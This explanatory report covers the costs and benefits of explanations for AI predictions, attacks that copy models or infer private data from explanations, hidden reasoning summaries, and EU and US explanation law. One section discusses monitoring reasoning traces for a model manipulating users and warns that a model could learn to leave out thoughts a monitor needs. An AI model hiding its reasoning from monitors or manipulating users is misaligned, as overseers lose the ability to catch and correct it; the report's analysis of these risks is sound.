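Suppose a model's answers are wrong 20% of the time, each error costs £5, and checking catches 60% of the errors. Checking then saves an average of 0.20 × £5 × 0.60 = £0.60 per answer. If the reader spends 10 seconds on each part of the explanation and the reader's time costs £12 an hour, each part costs just over 3 pence to read.

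| Parts | Cost of reading | Average saving | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | £0.20 | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| 18 | £0.60 | £0.60 | £0.00 |
| 32 | £1.07 | £0.60 | −£0.47 |

With these figures, reading more than 18 parts isn't worthwhile. This limit depends heavily on how much an error costs and how often the model is wrong. If an error cost £50, checking would save £6 per answer, and 32 parts would be well worth reading. If errors still cost £5 but the model were wrong only 2% of the time, checking would save 6 pence per answer, which is less than the cost of reading two parts.

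The time needed also depends on the kind of part. A claim or a reasoning step might take ten seconds, but Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants needed only a second or two per concept. At that speed, 32 concepts would cost about 15 pence in time. For simple concepts, the drop in recognition may therefore matter more than the time.

#### What the calculation leaves out

False alarms can remove the whole benefit. If the reader also rejects 10% of the correct answers, at £5 per mistake, the average loss is 0.80 × 0.10 × £5 = £0.40. That leaves £0.20 of the original saving, which equals the cost of reading six parts.

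The calculation also attributes every caught error to the parts, but readers who see only the answer would catch some errors too. If they caught 30% of errors, adding the parts would save only another £0.30 per answer. After catching an error, the reader still has to find the right answer.

The example also simplifies by fixing the share of errors caught at 60%, however long the list is. A longer list might include the one part that reveals the error, or it might make the reader check every part less carefully. Each additional part would have to raise that share by about 3.3 percentage points to be worth the extra effort. This becomes less likely as the list grows, because the first few parts have usually covered the most important points.

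The person who reads an explanation may not be the person harmed by a mistake. A clerk who has to process 60 applications a day saves time by skipping the explanations, but a wrong refusal harms the applicant. The maze experiment with bonuses suggests that people check more when they benefit from being right. An employer who gives clerks time to check could therefore help more than one who adds detail to the display.

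### What developers have to pay for

#### Labels

Producing the 28,470 concept labels for Bogani and colleagues' bird model would take about 17 hours at the speed of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants when they worked with eight concepts. At £12 an hour, this would cost a little over £200.

Labelling would cost more in practice. Those participants missed over a quarter of the concepts present, so a developer would want several people to label each picture. Labelling medical concepts would also require doctors, whose time costs far more.

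Developers can save money by using an existing collection of labelled pictures, but there are few large ones. The choice of collection also changes the explanation, so an existing collection may produce one that is useless to a reader. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network with two collections, the main concepts for a hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with one collection, and a plaything and a road with the other.

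#### Accuracy

A network that must base its predictions only on a short list of concepts can lose accuracy. In Espinosa Zarlenga's test with 22 bird concepts, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points.

Mistakes in detecting the concepts can add to the loss. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a concept like "toilet" is often harder for a network to recognise than a whole scene like "bathroom", although people tend to assume it is easier. On a detection scale from 0 to 100% that allows for how rare each item is, the median was 7.6% for a large set of everyday concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were meant to explain. For birds, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

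The problem is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of an existing network, and a network trained specifically to find the concepts should do better. Still, developers should check how well a model detects each concept before showing it to users, who would spend time reading a concept that the model often gets wrong and gain little from it.

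#### Extra text

Schröppel's structured solutions averaged 1,088.5 tokens with the largest model tested, compared with 345.1 for ordinary ones. Part of the increase was hidden markup that the program used to identify where each step began and ended. The model's accuracy was practically the same (95.9% and 95.3%), so the extra text served the display rather than improving the answers.

At an assumed price of £10 per million tokens, the additional text would cost less than a penny per answer, or about £7,400 for a million answers. The cost per answer is much less than the 20 pence of reading time in the worked example. Users also have to wait for the longer text.

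With ReTrace, the original model writes nothing extra, but a second model has to read and summarise the whole trace. That could be a lot to read, since Felder and colleagues cite a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions. Somebody also has to check that the summaries are right.

Testing a display with users can be cheap by comparison. Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $800 on their human studies.

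### Three ways to show less

#### Fewer parts

The simplest remedy is to show only the most important parts, as Bogani and colleagues did when they limited their display to six concepts. This saves the reader time, but the omitted parts may matter together. In the bedroom explanation, the eight largest weights add up to 11.9, ignoring plus and minus signs, and the other 29 add up to 11.3. A display of the top eight would leave out nearly half of the total weight, even though none of those 29 looks important by itself.

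This total overstates what a user would miss in a particular photograph, because a weight contributes only if the concept is present. A display can still show the gap by adding one bar for "everything else", like the residual in Zhou and colleagues' topiary garden example.

#### Grouping

Developers can also combine related parts, so that a loan applicant sees one bar for "finances" instead of separate bars for income and debt. But opposite effects within a group can cancel out. If income lowers the risk by 0.15 and debt raises it by 0.15, the combined bar is zero. The applicant would conclude that finances didn't matter, when both features had a large effect.

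Grouping doesn't always make reading faster. Lage and colleagues named each combination of conditions that appeared in several rules. This shortened the rules, but people took about 8 seconds longer to answer in the food version of the experiment and 13 seconds longer in the medicine version. They had to find each definition and connect it to the rules that used it. A familiar name like "finances" should cause less trouble than an invented one, though the experiment didn't test this.

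#### Detail on request

A display can start with a summary and let users open the parts they want, as ReTrace does. This seems safer than deleting parts because users can still open them, but they won't see an error in a part they leave closed. More than a third of the people who could change concepts in Bogani and colleagues' experiments never did so, which suggests that many users wouldn't open the parts either.

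The summary can also be wrong or misleading. In ReTrace's block layout, all phases start at the same size, so a phase with two steps looks as important as one with 50. The timeline shows the true proportions but shrinks short phases until they are easy to overlook, even though a crucial correction may take only one line.

Users therefore need a reason to open the relevant part of an explanation. In the apartment experiment, the model's weights apparently distracted people from errors, and a visible note about unusual cases helped them notice those errors. A developer could keep warnings on the first screen and put only the supporting detail behind a click. But this works only for problems the system can detect. If a model misread a chest X-ray without any sign of doubt, the doctor would see no warning.

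## What does disclosing the parts give away, and what does the law require?

Showing the parts of a prediction can reveal private information about individuals, help a rival copy the model, and help loan applicants raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers. EU and US law still give people a right to some explanation of certain decisions, but neither requires a company to give them its algorithm.

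### Copying a model from its explanations

When a rival copies a model, the company that paid to build it bears the loss. A linear score is the easiest kind of model to copy:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Some heatmaps show the gradient, which is how much the output changes for a small change in each input. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals the whole model. Without explanations, a rival could recover a model with 30 features in about 30 queries, each time setting one feature to 1 and the others to 0 to read off one weight.

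Contribution bars reveal almost as much. In a linear model with independent features, each SHAP bar is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose an applicant with £20,000 of debt gets a bar of +0.08 and another with £15,000 gets +0.03. The weight must be 0.01 per £1,000, and the average debt must be £12,000. Two applications that differ in every feature are therefore enough to work out all the weights.

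Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that gradients also make it much easier to copy a small neural network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Each of the h hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs, Aᵢ·x, and passes it on only if it is positive. As long as the same units are active, the gradient stays constant. The copying method searches along a straight line through the possible inputs for points where the gradient changes. At each such point, one unit switches on or off, and the change in the gradient gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign. After finding every unit, the method solves a set of linear equations to get the signs.

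For a network with d inputs and h hidden units, the number of gradient queries grows roughly as h log h, regardless of d. With predictions alone, it grows as d × h. For 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, that is about 460 queries compared with 78,400, ignoring constant factors. The proof applies only if no hidden unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs.

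#### What happens with larger networks

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of which tried to copy a model. In Milli and colleagues' experiments, a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the efficiency of gradients, because each one contains a number for every pixel. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

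Later attacks on larger networks still needed many queries. Miura and colleagues copied a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. With gradients, their copy reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a method without gradients needed 20 million. If a provider limited each customer to 1,000 queries a day, a rival would need almost seven years to make 2.5 million queries, unless it opened many accounts.

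Yan and colleagues trained copies of a model on either its predictions alone or its predictions and explanations. Adding explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two easy image datasets, and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones. An attack that used LIME or SHAP to choose its queries produced a close copy of a simple breast-cancer model after 100 queries, but the approach didn't work when the inputs were pixels.

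All 13 studies attacked models for tabular, image or graph data, so they don't show how much explanations would help someone copy a large language model.

#### Does hiding the bars help?

Hiding the bars gives limited protection if outsiders can still query the model freely. LIME and KernelSHAP need only a model's outputs, so a rival can calculate the contributions without the company's help. But this can take many queries. Each of Patel's explanations took 60,000 model runs. A bank that displays the bars would give a rival the same result from a single query.

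Adding noise to explanations doesn't necessarily help either. In one image study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, simple changes to the explanations altered the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

### Why providers show reasoning summaries

Disclosing reasoning traces can hurt a model's provider because rivals can train smaller, cheaper models to imitate the traces, a process called distillation. Showing users a summary instead of the full trace reduces this risk but gives them less to check.

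When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning traces and showed users a summary written by a model. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company said it wanted to be able to monitor the traces for signs of trouble, such as a model manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the traces to follow its policies or please users, and it did not want to show users traces without that training. It also listed user experience and "competitive advantage" among the factors it had weighed.

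Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* interprets "competitive advantage" as preventing other developers from training on the traces. Rogue Scholar's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) interprets it the same way and notes that OpenAI later accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models.

The monitoring argument supports leaving the traces untrained, but it doesn't by itself require hiding them, since a company could show users an untrained trace with a warning. The best reply is that offensive or embarrassing passages in published traces would become public problems, which would create pressure to train the model to avoid them. The model might then learn to leave out thoughts that a monitor needs to see. The monitoring argument also depends on the traces being faithful, as OpenAI acknowledged.

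#### What each provider shows

Practice has changed since 2024. In June 2025, Anthropic still showed full traces, according to Rogue Scholar, while OpenAI showed only summaries. Palod and colleagues report that by May 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all showed what appeared to be summaries.

DeepSeek chose to show users the full traces of its R1 model, which proved very popular. R1 is also open-weight, so anyone can download it. People who run such a model on their own computers can read all the text it generates, so its developer can't hide the trace.

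#### What users lose

A summary saves reading time, but it can leave out the detail that would have made a user doubt the answer. In the baseball trace that Chen and colleagues examined, the model noted that its statistics were uncertain. If a summary kept the statistics but dropped that note, the reader would have no warning.

Users also can't compare the summary with the original, and outside auditors have the same problem when they investigate why a model gave a harmful answer. Rogue Scholar reported in 2025 that no tools existed to assess how well summaries matched the full traces. At first, programmers who used o1 through OpenAI's developer interface paid for the hidden text without receiving even a summary.

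OpenAI admitted that hiding the traces had disadvantages. It tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This helps a user who wants to know how to solve a problem, but probably not one who wants to know about the model's doubts and abandoned attempts.

Rogue Scholar recommends different levels of access, with full traces for researchers and for businesses that use models in critical work. A hospital could then investigate a dangerous recommendation without the provider publishing every trace. The provider would still have to trust these customers not to train a rival model on the traces or pass them on.

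### Revealing information about people

Explanations can also expose private information about people who may never have seen them. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal that the person has the disease.

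Such attacks work because models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones. Shokri and colleagues found that the spread of the values in a gradient explanation can help distinguish training examples from new ones. Other attacks use the explanation to find the most important parts of an input, change those parts and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls.

Oksuz and colleagues warn that average results can hide the risk to a few people. In one test on home-loan data, an attack tried to identify who was in the training data by measuring how far each applicant was from a change that would have reversed the model's decision. When allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the people outside the training data, it correctly flagged 5.13% of those inside.

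The danger to those people depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker tests 1,000 people from the training data and 1,000 others, the attack would flag about 51 of the first group and 10 of the second, so 84% of the flags would be right. If the attacker tests the same 1,000 people and 99,000 others, it would wrongly flag 990 of the others, and only about 5% of the flags would be right. On other data, the same kind of attack sometimes did little better than guessing.

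The added risk from explanations is easy to overstate. In one study of image models, attacks based on seven explanation methods did well, but a version that used no explanations also greatly outperformed older attacks. Measuring how much an explanation reveals requires running the same attack with and without it.

#### Working backwards from a bar chart

A contribution chart can reveal the applicant's own data to anyone who obtains it. For the linear model above, rearranging the formula for a bar gives

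applicant's value = average value + bar / weight

If the average debt is £12,000 and the weight is 0.01 per £1,000, a bar of +0.08 means a debt of £20,000. An applicant who posts the chart online to complain about a refusal could reveal her debt, even if she crops out every figure except the bars.

Toma and Kikuchi showed that this reconstruction is exact for linear regression with exact Shapley values. Luo and colleagues extended it to more complex models, including neural networks, and tested it on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Their attacker submits invented records to learn how bars relate to inputs, then uses that relationship to infer another person's inputs from their chart. Limiting the number of queries doesn't protect someone whose chart has already leaked, so companies should store explanations as carefully as the data used to produce them.

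Omitting the bar for a sensitive attribute may not keep that attribute private. Duddu and Boutet could infer a hidden attribute from the remaining contributions because other features were correlated with it. For example, a chart without a bar for sex could still reveal an applicant's sex through the bars for occupation and working hours.

Some defences look promising. In a study of 15 explanation methods, membership leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no defence works equally well against every attack. A company therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants to protect its training data, its applicants' charts or the model itself.

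### Gaming the listed factors

Applicants game a model when they change a factor it uses without changing what that factor stands for. Milli and colleagues mention gaming as a legitimate reason to keep a model secret, because it can make the model's predictions worse, but they did not test this.

Suppose a lender treats savings above £5,000 as a sign that an applicant will repay. An applicant who learns this could borrow £5,000 from a relative, show the lender the balance and return the money a week later. Her score would rise, but she would be no more likely to repay. Someone who saves that much over a year would get the same score and would also be better able to cope with a lost job or a broken boiler.

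The table shows what could happen if 600 applicants already have the savings and 200 more reach the threshold after learning about it. The assumed default rates are 5% for people with real savings and 20% for those without.

| | Applicants above the threshold | Failures to repay | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| The 200 borrow the savings for a week | 800 | 70 | 8.75% |
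| The 200 really build up savings | 800 | 40 | 5% |

The lender bears the extra losses at first, but it may respond by raising interest rates or giving savings less weight. Either change would leave honest savers worse off because of other people's gaming.

Keeping the factor secret prevents both gaming and real improvement. A lender can often avoid this trade-off by choosing measures that are harder to fake, such as the average balance over 12 months. Some factors, such as a long record of on-time payments, are hard to improve without becoming a better borrower. The risk of gaming is therefore a better argument against using easily faked factors than against explaining decisions.

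### How much explanation the law requires

Three sets of rules show how differently lawmakers and courts have approached the question.

| | Individual parts | General account | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Which personal data the company used and how, but not necessarily a number for each | Yes, the procedure and principles applied | Not required, and not enough by itself |
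| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | Yes, the role of the AI system | Not required |
| US rules on credit refusals | The principal reasons, without their size or direction | Not required | Not required |

#### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile-phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court as case C-203/22.

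The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her personal data it used and how. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm isn't sufficient. The explanation must also be "easily accessible", according to the passage of the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

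The ruling doesn't prescribe a contribution chart or any other format. A chart would show which data mattered but may not be enough on its own, because it doesn't show what would have changed the decision. The words "actually applied" suggest that an unfaithful explanation would not meet the standard, however clear it is.

A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person affected and decides how much that person may see. The ruling also bars EU countries from adopting a blanket rule that denies access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

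Explaining what would have changed the result gives away some of the model. A statement such as "with £5,000 less debt, the answer would have been yes" reveals a point close to the boundary between acceptance and refusal. In a study of census data that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, a copy trained on such statements agreed with the original model about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. But the attacker in that study could submit any record. If a company explains only real decisions, and only to the people concerned, its model is much harder to copy, because a rival would need something like 1,000 genuine applicants.

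#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

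Under Article 86, a rejected job applicant might learn that software scored her application, that a recruiter interviewed only the ten highest scorers, and that her lack of management experience was a main reason for the rejection. Unlike the rules on purely automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final choice. It doesn't explicitly require the employer to show how many points each factor added or removed.

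Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the EU postponed many other rules on high-risk systems that summer. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. According to its explanatory text on EUR-Lex, the law keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. The rules on high-risk systems that it postpones are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which are delayed until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and isn't among the exceptions in Article 113, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

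However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. An employer could argue that until December 2027 no Annex III system officially counts as high-risk, so nobody can yet use the right. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed it too if they had wanted to delay the right. The applicant's reading fits the dates better, but a court may have to settle the question.

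#### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use AI. The regulation, quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires a specific statement of the principal reasons. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains these requirements in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

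The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In effect, the notice lists only the names of the most important negative bars in a contribution chart. A rival learns very little from this, but the applicant has to guess what to change and by how much.

The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The two can give different answers, as in this invented example:

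| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Late payments | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 12 |

Her largest shortfall is debt (25 points) when she is compared with people who only just passed, but late payments (25 points) when she is compared with all applicants. Both comparisons use factors the lender actually scored, but the first is probably more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time. SHAP contributions similarly depend on the choice of background.

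The CFPB also issued two circulars on how these requirements apply to AI. The first, from 2022, covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The second (CFPB, 2023) addressed whether lenders using AI could choose reasons from the agency's sample checklist even when those reasons were inaccurate. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

The withdrawal removed guidance about AI, but lenders in 2026 must still follow the regulation and give reasons. The commentary requires those reasons to be accurate, so a lender can't choose a convenient but false one from a checklist. This makes faithfulness a practical problem for lenders. If two runs of SHAP rank an applicant's factors differently, the lender has to decide which factors it can honestly call the principal reasons.

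Some states are adding their own requirements. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them. If a bank uses AI to refuse a loan, it will also have to show the customer all the data the AI used and let the customer correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. A list of data doesn't show how much each item mattered, but an applicant whose file contains someone else's late payment can find the error and have it corrected without knowing the model's weights.
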